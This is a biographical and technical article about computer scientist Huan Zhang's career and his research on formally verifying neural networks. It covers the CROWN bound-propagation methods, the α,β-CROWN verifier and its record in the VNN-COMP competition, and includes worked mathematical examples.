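# Huan Zhang: career and research on neural network verification

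## Education, posts and awards

Huan Zhang is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on mathematically proving how neural networks behave. He leads the team behind α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-CROWN"), an open-source program for such proofs that has won the field's international competition every year since 2021. Such proofs are needed because engineers would like to use neural networks to help fly aircraft, drive cars and dispense medicines, but they learn how a network behaves mostly by trying it out, which doesn't establish what it will do on inputs they haven't tried.

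### What it means to verify a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input and passes them through layers of simple units, called neurons, to produce a prediction or a command. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Many networks use ReLU, the function max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

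Suppose a neural network keeps an aircraft's nose level. It receives the pitch angle from a sensor and sends a command to the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. The sensor is noisy, so when the nose is exactly level, the reading may fall anywhere between −1 and 1 degree. An engineer wants to be sure that no such reading can cause a violent correction, and so requires that the elevator move by at most 1.5 degrees for every reading in that range. This requirement is a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for a given set of inputs.

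A simulator can try a million readings and still leave infinitely many untested in between. These gaps matter because networks can fail at isolated points right beside inputs they handle well, not only in large, obvious regions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Zhang (2021), shows a photograph of a bagel that a classifier labels a grand piano after a change too small to see. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the term formally. If a classifier gives the input x₀ the label c(x₀), then x₀ + δ is adversarial when c(x₀ + δ) ≠ c(x₀). One measure of the size of δ is the largest change to any one pixel.

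Formal verification replaces the sampling with a mathematical proof that the network meets its specification for every input in the set, whether a noisy sensor or an attacker produced that input. The proof covers only the set in the specification, so a proof about readings within 1 degree does not apply if the sensor ices up and reads 5 degrees.

A toy version of the controller shows why such proofs are hard. Let x be the reading, and let the network have two ReLU neurons whose values it adds together:

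y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

This is the absolute value of x, so the elevator never moves more than 1 degree and the specification holds. A program that works neuron by neuron calculates that each of the two neurons lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is true, but it is above 1.5, so it doesn't show whether the specification holds. It is too loose because the program doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never active together. If the readings are split into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, one neuron is zero in each half, so y is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

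A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The neuron-by-neuron program is sound because its upper bound can be too high but never too low. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which here is a reading that breaks the 1.5-degree limit. The neuron-by-neuron program is not complete, because it can end with no answer. Splitting can make it complete, but every neuron whose sum might fall on either side of zero doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network. It adds that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take a few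 hours to verify a single data point on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Much of Zhang's research since then has been on bounds that are quick to compute and tight enough for a verifier to need few splits.

### Zhejiang and Davis, 2012 to 2018

Zhang worked on computer hardware and optical networks before machine learning. He received a Bachelor of Engineering from Zhejiang University in 2012 and a master's degree in computer engineering from the University of California, Davis, in 2014, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's profile, *Huan Zhang*. The early papers listed on his homepage, *Huan Zhang (UIUC)*, include two from 2013. One is about elastic optical networks, in which an operator can divide a fibre's spectrum into slices of varying width and has to assign routes and slices without leaving unusable gaps. The other presents HySIM, a simulator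 for processors with many cores. A 2014 workshop paper proposes a "burst mode" for future chips, and in 2015 Zhang co-authored a field demonstration of a receiver that decoded a 100-gigabit-per-second optical signal in real time.

By 2016 he had moved to optimization, which here means the search for weights that make a model fit its data. His main collaborator was Cho-Jui Hsieh, who would become his doctoral adviser. According to Hsieh's own page, *Cho-Jui Hsieh*, Hsieh spent three years as an assistant professor of computer science and statistics at Davis. Zhang's hardware background remained relevant to the new work. When several processor cores train one model at once, each works from weights that the others are changing, and the calculation can slow down or fail to settle. Zhang and Hsieh published a fix for one such parallel method in 2016. That year they also published HogWild++, a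 decentralized scheme for the problem, with Venkatesh Akella, a co-author on the simulator and the burst-mode paper.

The most widely used result of Zhang's Davis years is probably code for LightGBM, a popular package for gradient-boosted decision trees. These models add up the predictions of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Building a tree requires repeatedly finding the feature and threshold that best divide the data. The exact method sorts all the values of a feature and tries every split point. LightGBM instead groups the values into a limited number of bins and tries only the boundaries between them.

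Zhang, Si and Hsieh (2017), in *GPU-acceleration for Large-scale Tree Boosting*, moved the binning onto graphics processors, which run very large numbers of threads at the same time. When many threads add to the same bin at once, they have to queue, which reduces the benefit of having so many. The new program packs four features into one word of memory, so that a thread handles four features of a data point together, and it starts neighbouring threads on different features so that they seldom add to the same bin at once. On the epsilon benchmark dataset, a $500 graphics card took 165 seconds, while XGBoost, a rival package running the exact search, took more than 4,100 seconds on a 28-core server to reach the same accuracy. That difference reflects both the binning and the hardware. The new program was seven to eight times as fast as LightGBM's own binning on an ordinary processor, which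 is a better measure of what the graphics card contributed. According to Zhang's homepage, the code went into LightGBM's official repository.

The verifier α,β-CROWN also recasts a calculation so that a graphics processor can do it in bulk. In the abstract of a later ISI talk, *How Can We Trust a Black-box?*, Zhang says it is up to two to three orders of magnitude faster than traditional verifiers on ordinary processors.

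Zhang received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), but he did much of his research with Hsieh before either of them was there. Weng and colleagues' 2018 paper on ReLU networks, which appeared at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning, still listed both men at the University of California, Davis. On 5 October 2018, UCLA's engineering school announced that Hsieh, a Davis professor, would arrive in November (UCLA Samueli, 2018). That November, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CROWN method, listed Zhang and Hsieh at UCLA. They therefore moved in autumn 2018.

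### UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois

Zhang's first major award was the IBM PhD Fellowship, which he held from 2018 to 2020 and probably received while still at Davis. The fellowship supports doctoral students whose research addresses problems important to IBM, and it provided a stipend, an education allowance and a mentor from the company's senior research staff. IBM chose 50 students in 2017, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Two Ph.D. Students Awarded IBM Fellowships* (Hodges, 2018), and 18 worldwide in 2018, according to the University of Maryland's *QuICS Doctoral Student Tongyang Li Receives IBM Ph.D. Fellowship Award*. IBM knew Zhang's work at first hand because he developed CROWN during an internship at IBM Research.

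Zhang completed his doctorate in computer science in 2020. His dissertation, *Machine Learning with Provable Robustness Guarantees*, is about proving the robustness of neural networks and tree ensembles, the kind of model that LightGBM builds. It also covers training methods that make such proofs easier, and reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may have to act on corrupted observations.

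In January 2021 Zhang became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University with Zico Kolter. They had already co-written a 2018 workshop paper on completing search queries. Also in 2021, Zhang was one of two winners of the Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML) Rising Star Award. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab sponsors the award, which goes to young researchers for contributions to the robustness and security of machine learning.

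Zhang received an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. Schmidt Futures (2022) named the first 15 fellows, three of them at Carnegie Mellon, on 8 November 2022. It asked applicants to imagine that AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050, and to say what happened and which problems people solved on the way. Fellows could receive up to $300,000 over two years, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's notice of a talk he gave as a faculty candidate, *Huan Zhang Joint CS/ECE Faculty Candidate Seminar* (2023), lists his grant at the full amount. According to Schmidt Sciences' page *Huan Zhang*, the money was for verification methods that would allow AI to be used in aircraft control, autonomous driving and medical procedures with guaranteed performance. Zhang won the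 fellowship as a postdoc but began the project at Illinois, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview.

Zhang gave his candidate talk on 30 March 2023. He left Carnegie Mellon in July and started in August as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Illinois, with affiliate posts in the Coordinated Science Laboratory and the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science. He has taught courses on introductory computing, machine learning, safe autonomy and the verification of embedded systems.

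Two honours on the Illinois list are less informative about his research. Zhang was a Collins Scholar in 2023–24, but this is a programme for the university's new engineering faculty, not a research prize. Participants meet on Fridays in the autumn to discuss course design and assessment, and staff observe their classes, according to *Collins Scholars*, a page from AE3, the college's teaching academy. All new faculty are invited, according to an account published by KEEN, an engineering-education network. The other honour is a 2025 Research Award from MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB software. The university does not name a project for it.

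### The NSF CAREER project

Zhang's most recent award is a 2026 CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty. It funds his plan to apply techniques from neural network verification to satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a much older and broader kind of problem.

An SMT problem combines equations, inequalities and logical connectives, and the task is to find values that satisfy all of it or show that none exist. For example, no numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1 and also either xy ≥ 0.6 or x ≥ 2, because within that circle xy never exceeds 0.5 and x never exceeds 1. To prove that a system is safe, engineers write down the conditions for a disaster, such as a car steering into an obstacle under the modelled conditions, and use an SMT solver to look for a solution. If the solver shows that there is none, the disaster cannot happen in the model.

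Neural networks make these problems very large and very nonlinear, often beyond the reach of existing solvers. According to its National Science Foundation abstract, the *CAREER* project would rebuild the solver around linear bound propagation, the idea behind CROWN, which encloses a complicated function between two linear ones. Reluplex adapted an SMT method to neural networks, and the project would bring ideas from neural network verification back to SMT solving.

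The first part of the plan is a procedure for deciding whether a set of nonlinear constraints can all hold at once. A network verifier starts with a stated range for every input. In a general SMT problem, some variables have no stated range, so the procedure has to infer the bounds it needs from the other constraints. It also has to track how constraints depend on one another, the kind of information that the neuron-by-neuron program discarded in the elevator example.

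The second part turns this procedure into a full solver that is "delta-complete", a weaker property than completeness. The solver reports either that no solution exists or that one exists when the constraints are loosened by a small tolerance, delta. With a tolerance of 0.2, it could accept x = y = 0.7 in the puzzle above, where xy is 0.49. This trade-off suits safety work because the solver may raise a false alarm, but its "no solution" result is still a proof. The project would wrap it in DPLL(T), a standard design in which one component picks a side of each "or", another checks the arithmetic, and the solver records failed combinations to avoid retrying them. The third part is an open-source implementation that keeps parallel hardware in use during the logical search.

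The National Science Foundation estimates that the grant will total $597,023 over the five years from August 2026 to July 2031, and has committed $368,343 so far. The grant is only months old and its abstract describes planned work, but the group had already started on the same class of nonlinear problems in *Neural network based method for solving SMT problems* (Lu, 2025), an Illinois master's thesis from May 2025 that Zhang supervised.

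## From adversarial attacks to the CROWN method, 2017 to 2020

Zhang's early work on robustness included an attack on classifiers called ZOO, which produced the image of a bagel that a classifier labels a grand piano. He worked on it in 2017 with Hsieh and IBM researcher Pin-Yu Chen, while he was a Davis student interning at IBM Research. The strongest attacks of the time needed the classifier's weights, which most real systems keep private. Other attackers trained a substitute model and hoped that images that fooled it would also fool the original. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can instead use only the scores a classifier returns for submitted images. The attack was about as effective as the best ones with full access to the model, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

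An attack can prove that a network is fragile but not that it is safe, because a better attack may succeed where one has failed. If an attacker finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.08 from the original image, the nearest one is at most 0.08 away. Showing that a network is safe requires a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Zhang spent most of his doctorate calculating such distances.

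### CLEVER, an estimate of robustness

CLEVER, a robustness score from early 2018, was the group's first attempt. Zhang developed it with Tsui-Wei Weng, a doctoral student of Luca Daniel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and with Daniel, Hsieh, Chen and others.

The score comes from a simple theorem. Suppose a classifier's score for "bagel" is 2 points above its score for "piano", and that near this image the lead never changes by more than 10 points per unit of distance. Then no change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2 can put "piano" ahead. In general, let g(x) be the lead of the predicted label over another label, and let L be the steepest slope of g near the image x₀. The other label cannot overtake for any change smaller than

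g(x₀) / L

L is hard to find because it is a maximum over infinitely many points. In the CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the steepest slope from each batch. They then estimated L from these slopes using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows.

Random points can miss a small, steep region, which makes L too low and the score too high, so CLEVER gives an estimate and not a proof. In the paper's tests on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the size of a known adversarial change for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. A true lower bound can never exceed that size. These errors appeared when the researchers measured changes by Euclidean distance, but not when they measured the largest change to any one pixel. On two other large networks, the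 error rate was at most 4%.

CLEVER could still compare networks that were far too large for any proof method of the time. Later in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues adapted it to defences that hide a network's slopes from attackers (*On Extensions of CLEVER*).

### How Fast-Lin and CROWN work

Fast-Lin, which the group presented in the summer of 2018, gives a proof. Weng, Zhang, Hsieh and Daniel wrote the paper with colleagues at MIT, Harvard and the University of Texas at Austin. CROWN generalized Fast-Lin that winter, and Chen was again a coauthor.

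The neuron-by-neuron method in the elevator example is called interval bound propagation (IBP). It loses information about how the neurons depend on the same input, which Fast-Lin and CROWN keep by bounding the network with linear functions of that input.

Take a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u. Unless l and u lie on opposite sides of zero, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, with l < 0 < u, because the ReLU bends inside the range. Both methods enclose it between two straight lines:

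αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN uses α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise.

CROWN's rule minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1, depending on whether |l| or u is larger.

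The program then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs. To find a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the sums in that layer. Those sums are themselves linear in the ReLUs of the layer before, so the program can repeat the replacement until only the input is left:

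f(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b

The program can minimize the right-hand side over a box of inputs without a search, by setting each xᵢ to its lowest allowed value if aᵢ is positive and to its highest if aᵢ is negative. For a classifier, f is the correct label's score minus another label's score, so a minimum above zero proves that the classifier does not choose that other label for any input in the box.

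The lines depend on l and u, which the program has to calculate first. To do this, it treats each hidden layer in turn as the output and runs the same procedure. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, whereas the work of an exact solver can grow exponentially. To measure robustness, the program tries larger and smaller boxes until it finds the largest one for which the proof succeeds.

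### A worked example

A function with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.2, for x from −1 to 1

The task is to prove that f is always positive. It is, because its true minimum is 0.2, which f reaches wherever x is at most −0.5 and both ReLUs are zero.

IBP bounds the first ReLU between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. The worst combination is 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8, but these values can't occur together, because the second ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the first is 1.5.

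For CROWN, the first ReLU has a positive weight and needs a lower line. Its sum runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so u is larger than |l|, the slope is 1, and ReLU(x + 0.5) ≥ x + 0.5. The second ReLU has a negative weight and needs an upper line. Its sum runs from −1 to 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Substituting both lines gives

f(x) ≥ (x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.2 = 0.5x + 0.2

This is lowest at x = −1, where it equals −0.3. CROWN's bound is tighter than IBP's, but both are below zero, so neither method proves the property.

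Fast-Lin does better than CROWN here. Its slope for the first ReLU is 0.75, which gives f(x) ≥ 0.25x + 0.075 and a minimum of −0.175. CROWN's rule makes the gap at each neuron small on average over the neuron's range, but the bound on the whole network depends on the gap at one particular input. The rule is therefore a heuristic supported by experiments.

### What the bounds achieved

The group tested the methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The distances below are the largest change to any one pixel, with a pixel's full range set to 1.

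On a toy MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex could find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, which averaged 0.078 over 100 images. The best attack found examples at an average distance of 0.081. CLEVER's estimate averaged 0.043, and Fast-Lin could rule out adversarial examples within an average distance of 0.031. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues reported that their method was more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex on such networks, but that the distances it proved were two to three times too small. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of about ln n of the true distance on every network with n neurons, when distance is measured as the total change over all pixels.

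Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN proved distances 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did on the larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average proved distance rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, while the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds on one processor core. On a four-layer MNIST network, the distance rose from 0.0082 to 0.0100 and the time from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. Networks with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute.

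These guarantees were still very small. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the best attack in the Fast-Lin paper needed an average change of 0.0218, about 13 times what CROWN could prove safe. The true minimum change needed to fool the network could be anywhere between the two. The change CROWN could prove safe was also less than half of 1/255, the smallest step in brightness an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

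CROWN's other advance was to handle functions other than ReLU. Tanh and the sigmoid, two S-shaped functions that some networks use, bend upwards below zero and downwards above it. Where the curve bends upwards, a tangent lies below it and a line joining its two ends lies above it; where it bends downwards, the reverse is true. Given such a pair of lines, the backward substitution works as before, and these functions added only about 20% to the running time. Zhang and others later used this flexibility to extend the method to many kinds of network in a software library, auto_LiRPA.

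Weng and Zhang contributed equally to CLEVER, Fast-Lin and CROWN, and all three appear in Weng's MIT thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020). Around the same time, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (later Zhang's postdoctoral supervisor) derived the same layer-by-layer calculation as Fast-Lin by a different mathematical method.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network's weights affect how much a verifier can prove about it, so Zhang also worked on training. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks the network and adjusts its weights to resist the attacks. This doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attacks may miss the worst case. Certified training instead adjusts the weights to improve a verifier's bound on the worst case. The true worst case cannot be worse than this bound, so a better bound gives a stronger guarantee.

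In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind got better training results in many settings with IBP than with linear methods, even though IBP's bounds are usually much looser. Zhang, Chen and colleagues investigated why in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), partly during an internship Zhang did at DeepMind. They found that IBP's bounds are so loose at the start that training is often unstable. Training with linear bounds was slow, and when the allowed changes to the input were large, it seemed to keep the weights too small for the network to fit the data well.

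They also found that IBP sometimes gives tighter bounds than CROWN. On one MNIST network trained with IBP, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, IBP failed to prove the correct label for 10.68% of test images and CROWN failed for 65.26%. Training with IBP had produced weights for which IBP's bounds were unusually tight.

Their method, CROWN-IBP, combines the two. One quick forward pass of IBP supplies l and u for every neuron, and CROWN's backward substitution then runs only once, from the output. For a classifier with ten labels, this backward pass costs roughly ten times as much as running the network normally. With full CROWN, the multiple grows with the total number of neurons. The training program minimizes the following loss, averaged over the training images:

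κ · L(x) + (1 − κ) · L(−[(1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP])

L is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The first term measures errors on the unmodified image x. In the second, m_IBP and m_CROWN-IBP are the two methods' lower bounds on how far the correct label's score exceeds each of the others. Their negatives replace the network's scores, so the program trains against a worst case. κ balances ordinary accuracy against provable robustness, and β balances the two bounds.

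Training begins with ordinary examples. The allowed pixel change, ε, then rises gradually from zero to its target, while β usually falls from 1 to 0. The tighter bound stabilizes early training, and later training relies on IBP. The researchers tried three schedules for κ: from 1 to 0.5, from 1 to 0, and 0 throughout. For the smallest pixel changes on CIFAR-10, they kept β at 1.

The table gives each method's lowest verified error across the three schedules, on the largest network tested. Verified error is the share of test images for which the program could not prove that the network gives the correct label throughout the box.

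| Test set and largest pixel change | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN-IBP | Error of the same CROWN-IBP network on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 1.82% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% | 2.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 54.02% |

The MNIST results are strong, but the last network in the table misclassifies more than half of all unmodified photographs. Most of the weakness is in the trained network, not the verifier. An attack already produced errors on 65.42% of the images, so a better verifier could prove robustness for at most another 1.5%.

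These were record results in 2019, and later training methods have improved on them. In his 2021 lecture slides, Zhang listed the drawbacks of certified training as poor accuracy on unmodified images, difficulty scaling to large modern networks, and low verified accuracy on everything except MNIST. He proposed using adversarial training for better accuracy and proving robustness afterwards, which would need a stronger verifier than CROWN.

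### The convex relaxation barrier

Zhang already had evidence that better lines would not make CROWN strong enough. With Hsieh and three Microsoft researchers, he had measured the most that any choice of lines could achieve. Their paper, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN and many similar methods are special cases of one scheme, which encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest such shape is a triangle, bounded above by the usual upper line and below by the ReLU itself. CROWN has to choose one lower line, while the triangle uses the lines of slope 0 and slope 1 together. The paper also proved that a different approach, based on the mathematical dual of the problem, has the same limit.

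Calculating the best possible bound required solving a separate optimization problem for each neuron's limits. The researchers solved these problems on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

The improvement was modest. One test allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1 on an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Wong and Kolter's fast method gave a verified error of 71.34%, and the best possible triangles reduced it only to 61.59%. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit reduced it to 34.37%. So at least 27% of the test images could be proven robust, but not by any method of this kind.

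The barrier matters much less for networks trained to be verified. On a network of the same size trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, the best triangle relaxation gave a verified error of 17.24%, close to the exact figure of 14.45%. Salman and colleagues therefore noted that the barrier need not limit certified training. But it was a serious problem for Zhang's later plan to verify adversarially trained networks.

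The same barrier applies to the worked example. At x = −0.5 both ReLUs output zero, but the triangle around the second one allows it to be as high as 0.25. Since 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, where 0.2 is the constant in f, no choice of lines can prove that f is positive.

The limit applies only to methods that enclose each ReLU separately, as a function of its own sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter way to enclose a single neuron, and its fast version proved more than the best possible method subject to the limit. Salman and colleagues had suggested another way around the limit, combining these relaxations with branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into cases as in the elevator example. Zhang took this approach in α,β-CROWN, which has superseded the original CROWN as a verifier. An optimizer adjusts the slopes that CROWN set by a fixed rule, and branch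 and bound handles the cases that remain undecided.

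## The α,β-CROWN verifier and its competition record

According to Wyllie's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (2024), work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020. Zhang continued it at Carnegie Mellon and then at Illinois. The α in the name refers to the slopes of CROWN's lower bounding lines, which an optimizer now adjusts. The β refers to a second set of adjustable parameters, which add the conditions from each split to the bound calculation.

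### Optimizing the slopes

In the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.2 for x from −1 to 1, CROWN set the lower slope of the first ReLU to 1 and reached a bound of −0.3. With an unknown slope α instead, the same substitution gives

f(x) ≥ α(x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.2 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.3

If α is above 0.5, the right-hand side is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.2 − 0.5α. If α is below 0.5, it is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 1.5α − 0.8. The best choice is α = 0.5, which removes x and gives a bound of −0.05. Because of the convex relaxation barrier, no choice of lines can give a tighter bound.

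In a real network, every unstable neuron needs a slope, and the best slope for one depends on the others. α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu, Zhang, Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, therefore uses gradient ascent, repeatedly moving all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound. Since any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, the bound holds even if the search stops early.

### Splitting into cases

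A bound of −0.05 doesn't prove that f is positive, so the verifier has to split. The natural place to split is x = 0, where the second ReLU bends.

- For x ≥ 0, the second ReLU equals x. With slope 1 for the first, f(x) ≥ (x + 0.5) − x + 0.2 = 0.7.
- For x ≤ 0, the second ReLU is zero. With slope 0 for the first, f(x) ≥ 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. It needs the optimizer as well as the split, because for x ≤ 0 CROWN's fixed rule would still set the slope to 1 and give the same bound, −0.3.

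On a larger network, the verifier repeats this process. It bounds each case, discards those it has proved and splits the rest, until it proves every case, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It can split the range of an input, which suits networks with few inputs, or split an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases.

Splitting on a poorly chosen neuron early in the search can force the verifier to do the same work in both halves. The usual method uses a quick score to shortlist neurons, then tries one split on each. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked two splits ahead at the start of the search and favoured splits that made progress in both halves. In tests on α,β-CROWN and Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, their method solved up to 57% more instances.

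### What β adds

In the example, the verifier could handle the split by shrinking the box of inputs to one half. A split on a hidden neuron is harder because the condition that its sum is at least zero usually involves many inputs, and the inputs that meet it don't form a box. Minimizing a linear function under such a condition is a linear program, and a general-purpose solver is too slow to run on millions of cases.

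β-CROWN, also from 2021, moves the condition into the function. Suppose that for x ≥ 0 the verifier had only CROWN's original bound, 0.5x + 0.2. Subtracting βx, with β at least zero, can only lower that bound where x ≥ 0, so in this half

f(x) ≥ 0.5x + 0.2 − βx

The verifier can now minimize the right-hand side over the whole box from −1 to 1, which gives 0.2 − |0.5 − β|. Setting β = 0 gives the earlier value of −0.3. Setting β = 0.5 raises the minimum to 0.2, which accounts for the condition without changing the box. In the proof above, β = 0 is enough because the optimized slopes had already removed x from both bounds.

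β is a Lagrange multiplier, and each split neuron has its own. Gradient ascent adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes, so every case requires the same arithmetic on different numbers, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. Wang was the first author of the β-CROWN paper, and Kolter was a coauthor.

### Later extensions

The calculations run on auto_LiRPA, which Xu, Zhouxing Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It treats a network as a graph of simple operations and bounds each one, so the same code works for convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers.

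GCP-CROWN (2022) added cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that link several neurons and can therefore overcome the convex relaxation barrier. In the worked example, ReLU(x + 0.5) is never smaller than ReLU(x), and adding that inequality proves f(x) ≥ 0.2 without a split. GCP-CROWN takes its inequalities from a conventional integer-programming solver, while BICCOS (2024), whose first author was Duo Zhou, derives them from the verifier's search. For example, if the verifier has proved every case in which two particular neurons are both active, an inequality can exclude that combination from the rest of the search.

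GenBaB (2024), led by Shi at UCLA, extended branch and bound to functions that don't bend at a single point, such as sigmoids and sines. It splits a neuron's range at a chosen point and bounds the function with new lines on each side. Its uses include verifying power-grid networks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems on networks that include sines, cosines and sigmoids.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these extensions, addresses a weakness that remained in β-CROWN. A split usually narrows the range from l to u that determines the lines around each ReLU, but recalculating these ranges for every hidden neuron in every case takes too much computation, so verifiers kept using the ranges calculated at the start.

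Clip-and-Verify narrows them with little extra computation by reusing bounds that were too weak to finish the proof. In the example, CROWN's failed bound was f(x) ≥ 0.5x + 0.2. A counterexample must have f(x) ≤ 0, which is possible only if 0.5x + 0.2 ≤ 0, so x must be at most −0.4. The verifier can therefore clip the box to the range from −1 to −0.4. On that range, the second ReLU is always zero and the first ReLU's sum runs from −0.5 to 0.1. CROWN's own rule now gives slope 0, and the bound becomes 0.2, which proves the property without a split.

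When a network has many inputs, the verifier clips the range of each one with a short formula, then updates the hidden neurons' ranges from stored linear bounds. Zhou and colleagues report that this took 0.3 seconds per case for one network with three hidden layers, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. A more precise version applies the conditions one at a time and finds the exact best β for each. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

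Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%, a figure that Zhou and colleagues attribute in their slides to a benchmark on drone controller stability. The saving in time is smaller because clipping itself takes time. The team reported in its 2025 competition entry that clipping cut the total running time for this type of problem by more than half.

### The competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has taken place every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN first entered in 2021 and began its run of wins that year. The organizers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark.

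A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, and giving no answer scores zero. The organizers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100. On one benchmark of 60 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one incorrect answer, for 440 points. Another tool, Vibecheck, gave 53 correct answers and none incorrect, for 530 points. After scaling, Vibecheck scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83.

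In 2024, α,β-CROWN came first in all 21 benchmarks, according to Wyllie. In 2025 it scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in the main track, ahead of George Mason University's NeuralSAT, which scored 1,430.2. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances and gave no incorrect answers.

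The 2026 contest was closer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 3,373 instances. These were the top four:

| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
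| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN also led a second track of six less widely supported benchmarks, with the maximum score of 600 against 574 for Vibecheck and 478 for PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List.

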